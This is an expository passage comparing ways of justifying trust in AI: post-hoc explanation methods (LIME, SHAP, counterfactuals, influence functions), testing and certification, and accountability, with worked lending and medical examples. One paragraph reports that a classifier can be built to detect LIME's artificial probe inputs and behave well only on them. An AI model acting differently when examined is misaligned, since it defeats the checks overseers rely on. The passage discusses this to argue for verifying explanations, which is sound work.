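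In these cases, people got usable explanations when they helped shape what the system calculates with and could inspect it afterwards. They wrote MYCIN's rules, reshaped a sepsis model's curves and chose the factors for sharing out food. Labels and test results leave nothing in a model that a person could read as a reason. Even the best participation mostly explains how the model reached its output. People with knowledge that was not in the system had to supply the medical reason for the tetracycline rule and the cause of the asthma pattern.

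Nobody knows of a comparable design for general-purpose large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A pneumonia model has one output and 46 inputs that a doctor would recognise by name. A language model can take in and produce almost any text, so nobody can list the concepts its answers ought to depend on. It also calculates those answers using billions of numbers, which no expert could review the way the physician reviewed the temperature curve.

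*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that partly explains a model's outputs through named concepts. It works well for sorting texts into categories, where developers can list the relevant concepts in advance. For writing text, the model also uses units without assigned concepts, so the named concepts show only part of what shapes the answer. Most human involvement in language models instead takes the form of training on human feedback. A rater may have an excellent reason for preferring an answer, but the training uses only the preference.

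## The case for explanation methods, and tests of their accuracy

Supporters of post-hoc explanation accept that training leaves no written reasons inside a model, but they argue that people can still explain its outputs by experimenting on it. A bank can change one fact about an applicant, run the model again and see how much its estimate changes. It can repeat this thousands of times, which it could hardly do with a human loan officer. On this view, human participation in development matters less than the reassurance suggests, because someone who never saw the training data can also test the finished model.

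### DARPA's programme

The US defence agency DARPA funded work on this idea through its explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the intended user as someone who depends on a system's recommendations, such as an intelligence analyst who needs to know why it flagged some activity for investigation. DARPA wanted systems that could explain their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and give users a sense of how they would behave in future.

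DARPA planned three strategies: changing neural networks to learn more explainable features, developing models with a readable structure, and "model induction", which treats any model as a black box and experiments on it to infer a simpler approximation. Model induction suits a model that somebody else has built, since it requires only the ability to run the model.

Gunning and Aha describe the aim as appropriate trust, which includes knowing when to doubt a system. They thought that no automatic measure could settle whether an explanation worked, so the programme planned experiments in which people did tasks with full explanations, partial ones or none. Such experiments mainly measure how useful an explanation is. People can find an explanation clear and persuasive even when it misdescribes the model, so its faithfulness to the model has to be tested separately.

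### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the best-known black-box methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes no attempt to describe the whole model. It describes how the model behaves near one particular input. To explain why a model rates a book review as positive, it works as follows:

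1. List the words in the review. (For a photograph, divide the picture into patches of similar pixels.)
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of words removed.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
5. Fit a short weighted sum to the recorded outputs, using no more than a fixed number of words.

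The fitting step makes this total as small as possible:

Σ closeness(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's output for it, and g(z) is the output of the weighted sum. The weights in g are the explanation. A user might see that "gripping" counted strongly for the positive rating and "overlong" slightly against it.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models whose workings they knew. They trained two readable kinds of classifier on reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each to using at most ten words to rate any one review. They could then list the words that had produced a rating and count how many appeared in LIME's explanation. On average, LIME's explanations included more than 90 per cent of these words for both classifiers and both sets of reviews.

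This test is fair but easy. Researchers can list the correct words only for a model that is simple enough to read without LIME. The test also checks whether the right words appear in the explanation, not whether they have the right weights.

A small example shows how the weights can go wrong. Suppose a model gives the two-word review "not bad" a 0.8 chance of being positive. With "not" removed the figure is 0.2, with "bad" removed it is 0.3, and with both removed it is 0.5. If all four versions count equally, the best-fitting sum is

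0.30 + 0.20 × (not) + 0.10 × (bad)

where a word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The sum credits "bad" with making the review more positive. That is true when "not" is also there and false otherwise, and a plain sum can't express the condition. It also misses each of the four outputs by 0.2.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind if a model's behaviour is highly irregular even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits the altered copies and showing users the result. This would work in the "not bad" case, because an error of 0.2 on every copy is a clear warning.

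A local model's estimates also depend on how "close" is defined. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) reports that simple local models can give widely varying estimates of an input's importance even with only one input. A line fitted very near one point on a curve may slope upwards, while a line fitted to a longer stretch of it slopes downwards. A user who sees only the slope can't tell how much of the curve the line was fitted to.

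### Sharing out a prediction

SHAP, the main alternative to LIME, uses a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the model's inputs as the players. The payoff is the difference between the model's output for this person and its output for some baseline. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the output, and averages those changes over every possible order. The order matters because inputs can strengthen or weaken each other's effects.

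Suppose a model uses an applicant's income and debt to estimate her risk of default at 0.70. To work out how much each contributed to this estimate, the bank picks a reference person and replaces that person's details with the applicant's, one at a time. The table gives the model's output at each stage for two reference people, A and B.

| Inputs set to the applicant's values | Starting from A | Starting from B |
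|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Debt only | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If income goes in first, it raises the risk from A's 0.20 to 0.35, an increase of 0.15. If it goes in after debt, it raises the risk from 0.40 to 0.70, an increase of 0.30. Income's score is the average of the two increases, 0.225. Debt adds 0.20 if it goes in first and 0.35 if it goes in second, so its score is 0.275. The two scores add up to 0.50, the gap between A's risk and the applicant's.

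With B, income lowers the risk by 0.05 in either order, so its score is −0.05. Debt raises the risk by 0.25 in either order, so its score is 0.25. The scores again add up to the correct gap, 0.20. The model and the applicant are the same in both calculations, but income counted against her in the first and in her favour in the second.

Both answers can be correct. If the model treats higher earners as safer, the sign probably changes because A earns more than the applicant and B earns less. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that people should read all such scores as contrasts. Each set explains why this applicant's risk differs from that of a particular reference person or group. A bank that tells her "your income raised your risk" without naming the comparison has left out part of the explanation, and it could have picked a comparison that gave the opposite sign.

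Averaging over several reference people still requires choosing them. If A and B count equally, income scores 0.0875 and debt 0.2625. An applicant who received only these averages would conclude that her income hurt her a little, and wouldn't know that the two comparisons disagreed. Merrick and Taly propose reporting how the scores vary across reference people, along with confidence intervals for the averages.

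The applicant also can't tell from her income score of 0.225 whether a small pay rise would help. The calculation for A uses the model's output at just four points, so any two models that agree at those points get identical scores, even if an extra £1,000 of income would lower her risk in one and raise it in the other.

### What the uniqueness theorem leaves open

For a model with M inputs, the general formula for the score of input i is

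φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The quantity v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S take the applicant's values. The factorial term is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Calculating exact scores for the pneumonia model, which uses 46 facts about each patient, would require outputs for 2⁴⁶ sets, about 70 trillion. For models with many inputs, software therefore usually has to estimate the scores or exploit the model's structure.

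Much of SHAP's appeal comes from a theorem. Lundberg and Lee list three properties that a set of scores ought to have. The scores should add up to the output being explained. A missing input should get a score of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score should not fall. Among explanations that take the form of a sum, only Shapley values have all three properties.

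However, the theorem takes v as given, and most models can't run with an input missing, so somebody must first decide what the model's output is in that case. The worked example replaced the missing input with a reference person's value, a method that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the model's average output over people who share the known inputs. They then offer shortcuts, some of which assume that the inputs are independent. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that these versions give such different results that the uniqueness theorem loses its meaning.

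### Credit for inputs the model does not use

Merrick and Taly show how far the versions can diverge, using a model simple enough to check by eye. In their example, a removals company uses a program that recommends every male applicant and no female applicants. Its inputs are whether applicants are male and whether they lift well, but only the first affects the recommendation. Of the applicants, 50 per cent are men who lift well, 40 per cent are men who don't, and 10 per cent are women who don't. The table shows how four versions of the Shapley method explain the recommendation of a man who lifts well.

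| Version | How it fills in a missing input | Score for being male | Score for lifting well |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP as first defined | Averages over applicants who share the known inputs | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| KernelSHAP | Draws from all applicants | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| QII | Draws each missing input separately | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| IME | Treats all possible values as equally likely | 0.50 | 0.00 |

SHAP's original definition gives lifting half the credit, although the program never uses it. The average recommendation across all applicants is 0.9, and this man gets 1.0, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.1 between his sex and his lifting. The average is 1.0 among men and also among good lifters, because every good lifter in the pool is a man. Whichever fact is considered first therefore gets the whole 0.1, and SHAP averages over both orders, which gives each fact 0.05. A company accused of discrimination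 could present these scores as evidence that its program gives equal weight to sex and strength.

The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model on 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model was given ten facts about each patient but used only three (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement). The version of Shapley that averages over similar patients gave non-zero scores to the seven unused facts, while Baseline Shapley correctly gave them zero. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, the averaging version gave all ten facts identical scores, because no two patients then shared an exact value and any one fact was enough to identify the patient and determine the prediction.

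A defender of the averaging version can say that it measures how much each fact would help somebody guess the model's output. Knowing that an applicant lifts well does help with that guess, since it reveals that he is a man. This is a legitimate thing to measure, but someone investigating the program for discrimination wants to know which inputs it uses.

Even an attribution score that describes the model perfectly can mislead people about the world. Suppose a clinic estimates the risk of a disease from body weight, but weighs patients in their clothes. It records the reading on the scales and, separately, the weight of the clothes, and the best model subtracts the second from the first. A patient with a reading of 84 kg and 4 kg of clothes is compared with a reference patient with a reading of 80 kg and 2 kg of clothes. In kilograms, the reading scores +4 and the clothes score −2. Both scores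 are faithful to the model, but a doctor could take the −2 to mean that heavy clothes protect against the disease. The clothes have nothing to do with the disease, and the model uses their weight only to correct the reading. Statisticians call an input like this a suppressor variable.

### What would have changed the decision

Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the inputs that would have led to a different output, rather than assigning each input a share of the credit. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. The aim is usually to find the smallest such change, and the applicant can use the explanation without understanding anything about the model.

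The four-number lending model put the rejected applicant's chance of repaying at 0.73, and she needed more than 0.80. Several changes would have got her the loan:

- no missed payment in the past two years (0.87)
- an income of 3.5 times the loan instead of 3 (just over 0.80)
- nine years at her address instead of five (just over 0.80)

Which change is smallest depends on how many years at an address count as equal to one missed payment, and the model doesn't determine that. The second change is probably the most useful, because she can make it today by borrowing a seventh less. She can't undo the missed payment. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends offering several varied counterfactuals because a single one may depend on something the person can't change.

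A counterfactual is easier to verify than a set of scores. If the bank changes the application as the counterfactual describes, runs the actual model and gets an approval, the counterfactual is true of that model, with no approximation involved. Further conditions must hold for it to be reliable as advice.

One assumption is that the other inputs stay the same. According to the explanation, the applicant would be approved after nine years at her address "if nothing else changes", but other things will change while she waits. After two years, the missed payment drops out of her record and she has lived at the address for seven years, so her estimate rises to about 0.89. The statement about nine years is true of the model, but if she relied on it, she would wait four years instead of the two she needs.

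The bank must also still be using the same model and cut-off when she comes back, and retraining could change both. The suggested change should be one that real applicants make. A counterfactual may describe a combination of values that no past borrower had, and the bank has little evidence that the model works well for such applicants.

A counterfactual shows a loan applicant what would change her score, not what would make her more likely to repay. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* states that its definition of a counterfactual requires no knowledge of cause and effect. If people with long tenancies repay more often because they have steady jobs, staying longer in the same home will raise an applicant's score without making her more likely to repay.

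The smallest change that switches an image classifier's label can be useless to people as an explanation. Researchers who attack these classifiers search for the same kind of change, as the 2017 paper points out, and often find a faint adjustment to thousands of pixels that nobody can see. This adjustment correctly describes how the model behaves and reveals a weakness that developers should know about, but a person who wanted to know why the program labelled a bus as an ostrich would learn nothing from it.

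### Tracing an output back to the training data

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals all take the trained model as given. But example-based explanations trace an output to the examples the model learned from, which brings them closer to the human work of collecting and labelling data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates how a prediction would change if one training example were left out.

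The direct way to find out is to delete the example and train the model again. With the bank's 50,000 past loans, that would mean 50,000 retrainings. Koh and Liang use a formula from statistics instead:

change in test error ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

Here n is the number of training examples. ∇L(example) describes how the error on a training example changes as the model's adjustable numbers change, and ∇L(test) does the same for the case being explained. H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the trained model, and therefore how much the rest of the data limit changes to those numbers. A positive result means that the example helped, because removing it would increase the error on the case being explained. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the same idea to the model's confidence in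 its prediction, so a positive score means that the model would have been less confident without the example.

The training examples that affect a prediction are not always the ones most similar to the input. Koh and Liang studied a model that tells handwritten sevens from ones, and found that some training images of a seven made it less sure that a new image was a seven, because they looked so different from the new image. A simple measure of similarity did not identify these training images.

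Unlike attributions, influence estimates can be compared with a correct answer. Koh and Liang trained a model on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and picked a test image that it got wrong. For each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, they removed the image, retrained the model and measured the change in its loss on the test image. The estimates closely matched the measured changes.

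The theory behind the formula assumes that training has found the single best set of numbers and that the error curve around it is shaped like a smooth bowl. Neural networks generally break both assumptions. Koh and Liang report that the estimates remain informative in such cases, a weaker result than the close match they found for the simpler model.

For the rejected applicant, an influence method would produce a list of the past borrowers whose records did most to lower her estimate. She couldn't do much with it, and the bank probably couldn't show it to her for privacy reasons. It would be more useful to the bank's staff, who would know what to fix if the list were full of loans with the same data-entry error. Of these methods, this one gives the people who prepared the data the best chance of seeing how their work affected a particular output.

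### How often anyone checks

An organisation can run LIME or SHAP with free software and a few lines of code, and many don't check the explanations they get. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, reviewed 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied AI to a practical problem, used a post-hoc method and called the result explainable or interpretable. They counted any attempt to assess the explanations, even a case study, as an evaluation, but 152 of the papers (81 per cent) contained none. Of the 102 papers that relied on the SHAP software alone, 92 didn't evaluate its explanations.

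The review covered only papers that were free to read and that mentioned LIME or SHAP, so the exact percentage may not apply elsewhere. Still, the finding suggests that when a developer calls a system explainable, it may mean only that somebody ran a program and printed its scores.

Checking explanations is especially important because a developer may have reasons to hide what a model does. Mainali and Weber cite work by Slack and colleagues showing that a classifier can be built to make post-hoc methods give misleading explanations. LIME, for example, runs the model on artificial inputs, such as reviews with half their words missing. A model that can detect these inputs could behave well on them and badly on real ones.

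Researchers who specialise in explanation do better, though less than one might hope. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77 per cent proposed a new method and 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11 per cent formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. These figures are approximate because the team used a language model to read the papers. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them.

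The shortage of definitions weakens the faithfulness tests. In the hiring example, KernelSHAP is faithful to the inputs the program uses, while SHAP's original definition is faithful to what those inputs reveal about its output. Unless researchers state which question an explanation should answer, they can choose a test that suits their method. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that the field still has no standard way to define or evaluate explainability.

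Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Cynthia Rudin, are less radical than Afroogh and colleagues. They would let the development of explanation methods continue, but would give priority to saying what an explanation is for and how someone could show it to be wrong.

They consider the objection that explanation research might advance as deep learning did, through trial and error, with theory following later. They answer that builders of deep learning systems could see their predictions getting better, whereas researchers on explanation have no comparably clear sign of progress. This seems right for explanations of large networks but less convincing for influence estimates and counterfactuals, because researchers can check those by retraining or rerunning the model.

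### Faults that explanations have exposed

The best evidence for post-hoc methods comes from debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier trained to tell messages in a Christian newsgroup from messages in an atheist one. It correctly classified 94 per cent of the messages held back for testing, which most developers would consider a success. LIME showed that some of its predictions rested on message-header words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". In the training data, "Posting" appeared in about a fifth of the messages, and 99 per cent of those came from the atheist newsgroup.

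To find out how much this mattered, the team tested the classifier on web pages about the two subjects. It was right only 57.3 per cent of the time, when guessing would have scored about 50. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words, scored 69.0 per cent on the web pages, but its 88.6 per cent on the original test was lower than the first version's score. Anyone who chose between the two using only the original test would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages. People with no training in machine learning also used the explanations to improve the faulty classifier by deleting words that looked irrelevant.

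In another case, the team deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to label animals by their background. When it mistook a husky for a wolf, LIME's explanation highlighted the snow. Most of the graduate students who saw the explanations then identified the problem.

These successes don't require perfect faithfulness. A developer who sees "Posting" near the top of a list needs only a hint about where to look, because she can test it by deleting the word, retraining the model and measuring the difference. The plant scientists who corrected the sugar beet model used explanations in the same way. Despite their objections, Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging.

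The method is much less reliable for showing that a model has no faults, because its explanations can miss some of them. LIME can highlight snow because snow fills a patch of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labelled every sepia-toned photograph as "retro", no selection of patches could explain it, since the tint covers the whole image. People could also easily recognise the faults in the newsgroup and wolf examples once the relevant words or patches were highlighted, but they might not notice a misleading pattern in an unfamiliar medical scan.

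Defenders of these methods therefore have the strongest case when they claim to answer a narrow question that somebody can check. The bank can run the model again to see whether this application would have succeeded with a smaller loan, or whether the recommendation changes if only the applicant's sex is altered. Explaining why the model refused her is harder, because the answer depends on whom she is compared with, how missing inputs are filled in and how large a change counts as small.

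Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that post-hoc methods are often the only ones available for large language models, whether they examine the model's inputs, internal workings or written reasoning. By contrast, a bank that lends on the basis of three facts needs LIME or SHAP only if it chooses a model more complicated than the four-number model.

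## The case for resting trust on testing and accountable institutions

Some writers argue that people should trust an AI system if somebody has tested it on the task it will perform and somebody has to answer for its mistakes. They reject the assumption, shared by supporters of human participation and supporters of explanation methods, that somebody should be able to say how a model produced its output before people trust it. Doctors, for example, have good reason to prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown what the drugs do.

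### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex London made an influential version of this argument in 2019. It has four premises:

1. People expect experts to explain their decisions because in some fields, such as structural engineering, experts know nearly all the relevant causes. An engineer can work out in advance what load a bridge will bear, and why.
2. Medicine is different. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies patients' moods.
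3. Where people understand causes poorly, careful trials are a better guide than theories. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false.
4. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to read can harm patients through missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

London concludes that regulators should limit each medical AI system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, rather than require all medical AI to be explainable. Before hospitals adopt a system, trials should also compare its effects on patients with those of ordinary care.

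The fourth premise matters only if the opaque model is more accurate, and Rudin denies that it usually is when the inputs are a table of meaningful facts. If a readable model performs equally well, London's argument gives a hospital no reason to choose the opaque one. His argument is stronger for scans, where neural networks have brought large gains. London also thinks the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data shows the need to test a model on the exact decision it will inform. But testing that decision directly would have meant withholding intensive care from some patients with asthma, whereas reading the model exposed the problem without putting anyone at risk.

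Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to post-hoc explanations in health care. They doubt that current methods can make decisions about individual patients transparent or win the trust of medical staff, as advocates hope. They recommend thorough validation instead, including tests on data from outside the places where developers built the model. For example, a heat map on a chest X-ray may highlight the correct part of the lung without showing whether the model responded to a tumour or to a medical device in the same place. A test on patients whose diagnosis doctors have confirmed would at least show how often the model is wrong.

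Requiring explanations also creates a practical problem. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* notes that many of the AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration use models that nobody can interpret. If developers were required to explain these devices, they would, for now, add post-hoc explanations, which may not accurately reflect how the models reach their outputs.

### Computational reliabilism

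Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), developed a theory of knowledge that supports this position, which they call computational reliabilism. They wrote about computer simulations, whose steps are too numerous for anyone to follow. Their starting point is the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares two espresso machines. A bad machine may produce one good cup by luck, but a good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next will be good too. For a computer system, the same idea is:

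P(next result is right, given a reliable system) > P(next result is right, given an unreliable system that was lucky once)

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma apply the theory to medicine with an imaginary system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that if dose-AI is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that the dose it gives is right, even though none of them can trace the calculation.

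The staff still need evidence that dose-AI is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that a program correctly solves the mathematical problem its designers set. Validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness.** Researchers check whether differently built models agree. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people while the other grouped them by region, gave very similar dates for the peak. The second put the share of people infected 5 to 10 per cent higher.
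- **Past successes and failures.** Engineers learn which techniques have worked and which have failed in earlier systems.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether results fall within a plausible range. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Human participation therefore counts for something in this theory, but as evidence that a system works rather than as a source of explanations.

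Durán and Jongsma also use the theory to argue against post-hoc explanation. A simple model that explains a complex one is itself an algorithm, so its users need a reason to trust it too. But the same problem affects evidence of reliability. A simulation that depends on random numbers is reliable only if the program that generates them is, and the methods used to test that program must be reliable too. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain ends. In practice it probably ends at methods that the relevant experts no longer doubt, which makes trust in the system depend partly on trust in those experts.

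Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent about whether trust requires transparency. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021) that Durán and Jongsma call reliability sufficient in one place and transparency "necessary" in another. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), the pair reply that nobody needs to examine the algorithm's inner workings. They add that different kinds of evidence support different degrees of trust, and that other kinds can be included, such as a measure of how uncertain the system is about each answer.

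### Certification by experts

Afroogh and colleagues propose a more practical arrangement. Experts in a field would agree on standard tests for AI predictions, panels would certify systems that performed well under controlled conditions, and organisations would record how accurate the predictions turned out to be. The public could then rely on AI as patients rely on prescriptions, trusting a certified doctor and pharmacist without knowing the pharmacology.

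The comparison leaves out much of what makes prescriptions safe. A doctor's approval is worth having largely because others have already tested the drug on many patients. Afroogh and colleagues want experts to certify systems and to verify their outputs, which are different safeguards. Checking an output works only if the expert can recognise a mistake, and organisations often want AI because experts are scarce or slow. Experts who reject every recommendation they disagree with will also reject some that were right.

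Afroogh and colleagues also acknowledge that experts may share the biases of their discipline, that reviews may delay useful systems, and that powerful interests may capture the bodies that issue certificates. Certification is easier to defend when evidence can show that the experts are wrong. For example, biologists hold a competition every two years to compare programs that predict protein shapes. One of these programs, AlphaFold 2, has predicted more than 200 million structures, and Beisbart reports that comparisons with data show that a high fraction are highly accurate.

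### The people who answer for a system

Testing provides evidence about the system, while accountability gives people a reason to test it honestly and act on the results. Bryson holds that no one should trust AI itself, because trust belongs between people, and programs are things people make and must answer for. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues more generally that societies should aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust. People place trust well when they give it to those who are competent, honest and reliable, and they need evidence to tell who is.

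*I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms at face value*, a study of AI in diagnosing rare diseases, discusses a similar idea of "indirect trust", where trusting a medical AI can mean trusting the people who develop and regulate it. But the people interviewed said they would also need to trust the tool's performance. They were right to want both, since an honest and careful company can still produce a poor model.

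On this view, the purpose of human involvement is accountability. The people who build, sell or use a system can be responsible for it without being able to explain each output. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors remain responsible for how they use MRI scanners, even though they can't fully explain the scanners' inner workings.

Durán and Jongsma also separate believing a result from acting on it. If a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, one doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction and put safety first, so the algorithm's accuracy can't determine which of them is right. Durán and Jongsma want a human to make such decisions, and in their reply to critics they ask doctors to understand the quality of the input data and judge whether an output is reasonable.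 A review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, similarly finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

Véliz and colleagues raise a problem that neither tests nor human oversight can easily solve. A system that recommends chemotherapy may give a longer life more weight than freedom from pain. If the doctor and patient can't see this, they can't correct for it, and an accuracy test won't reveal it because there is no correct answer to test against. Durán and Jongsma suggest that such systems should offer several treatments with their risks and leave the choice to the patient. This helps, though the system's ranking of the treatments will still depend on the hidden weighting.

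### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic system on 300 independent cases and the system gets every one right. It may still make mistakes, because a system that rarely fails will often get 300 cases right by luck. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 cases |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
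| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

Setting (1 − p)³⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0099, or just under 1 per cent. The test rules out higher failure rates at 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a system with a higher rate would pass without a failure less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the same limit. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, the hospital would need about 30,000 cases without a failure.

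Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on the use. If the system reads 100,000 scans a year, the test is compatible with almost 1,000 mistakes a year, which might be far fewer or far more than doctors would make.

The calculation also depends on how the hospital chose the cases. If the 300 scans came from 30 patients with ten scans each, they might provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases, and the limit would rise to about 10 per cent. If only 15 of the 300 patients were children, the test could not rule out a failure rate as high as 18 per cent among children. If the developer kept adjusting the system until it passed on the same 300 cases, the 1 per cent limit would no longer hold, because the developer would have fitted the system to the test.

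### Flaws that tests miss

Even a large test can mislead if the test cases share a flaw with the training data. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people with no convictions. The network's AUC was 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that it classified about 95 per cent of the faces correctly, but AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, so its accuracy may have been different.

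Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" assigned at random. Its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about the same as guessing. This is good evidence that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, but not that the difference was related to crime. If the people in one set had smiled more, for example, the same would have been true in the test photographs, and the network could have classified them accurately by detecting smiles.

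Durán answers that accuracy is only one sign of reliability, alongside research standards and expert judgement. He argues that nobody has grounds for calling a person a criminal from facial traits alone, however accurate the network appears. This is a convincing reason to reject the network, but it relies on knowing that the network classifies people by their faces. When a model uses thousands of facts about each person, somebody has to find out which of them affect its outputs before experts can object. Afroogh and colleagues mention a sepsis prediction model that turned out to detect patterns in the hospital's workflow rather than the disease. Testing and explanation are therefore less separate than they appear in the debate, because an explanation method can show testers what to test next.

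A model can also pass a fair test and become unreliable later. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that judges how severe a cancer is and has learned that patients from one postcode, where a factory releases toxic waste, tend to have more serious cases. Five years later the factory has closed, but the system still treats patients from that postcode as higher risk, and some have surgery they don't need. Doctors would find this hard to notice, because a patient whose harmless tumour was removed looks like a patient who was treated successfully. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal the error.

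They also identify a weakness in the comparison with medicines. Aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas developers often change their models. London anticipates part of this problem by asking hospitals to continue auditing systems as clinical conditions change. Location also matters. According to Durán and Jongsma, IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen. A certificate should therefore state the model version, location and patient group it covers, and should lapse when any of these changes.

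### Reasons for the person a system refuses

If a bank proves that its lending model misjudges only one applicant in a hundred, it has a good reason to use the model. But that doesn't help an applicant whose file contains a missed payment by someone else with the same name. To appeal, she needs to know what information counted against her.

Supporters of testing can reply that she doesn't need an explanation of the algorithm for this. The bank can show her the facts in her file, tell her which change would have led to approval, and let her appeal to somebody who can reverse the decision. Durán and Jongsma similarly want doctors to explain what the recommended treatments would mean for the patient rather than how the algorithm works.

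This is enough if the record is wrong. But an applicant whose record is correct may object that the model gives too much weight to years at an address. With the four-number model, the bank can tell her the weight and defend or change it, while a large neural network may have no single weight the bank could give her. For decisions that people should be able to contest on these grounds, an interpretable model has an advantage that good test results don't remove.

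Some philosophers think this asks more of machines than of people. Durán and Jongsma cite a 2019 paper by Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the assumptions that AI should be more transparent than human decision-makers and that anyone can effectively inspect a human decision. London agrees that people often rationalise their decisions afterwards. The doctors who couldn't justify the MYCIN rules they followed are an example.

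The comparison with opaque people is fair, but institutions already have ways of coping with them. A loan officer who gives a reason commits herself to it. Her manager can check whether the reason is true, whether the bank's policy allows it and whether she applied it to the last applicant, all without knowing what happened in her brain. A feature attribution doesn't commit anyone to treating the next applicant the same way. A single model can also repeat the same mistake at every branch, whereas a hundred officers will have different blind spots, so an applicant whom one of them misjudges may succeed with another.

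In another respect the model compares well with a loan officer, because the bank can rerun the model with one fact changed and could hardly do the same with a person. The opacity of human decisions is therefore a good argument against demanding a complete account of a model's calculation, but an organisation should still test the model and give people reasons they can challenge.

### Outside checks on frontier developers

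Independent testing is least settled for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. By October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily promised to accept embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within the company. These evaluators could see models before release and examine failures that the company might prefer not to publish, but their independence will depend on who pays them, what they may inspect and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028.

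Auditing a general-purpose model is harder than testing a diagnostic tool in a hospital. The hospital can draw 300 cases from the patients it expects to treat, but nobody can list all the requests that users of a general-purpose model will make. Good results on one kind of request are little evidence of how the model will handle others.

The problem grows when models work as agents, which choose their own tools and take a series of actions. Afroogh and colleagues note that the order and number of these actions can vary between runs, so they recommend enforcing limits while agents are working and keeping tamper-resistant records of their actions. Investigators could use these records to establish which actions an agent took and who authorised them, even if nobody could explain why the model chose them.

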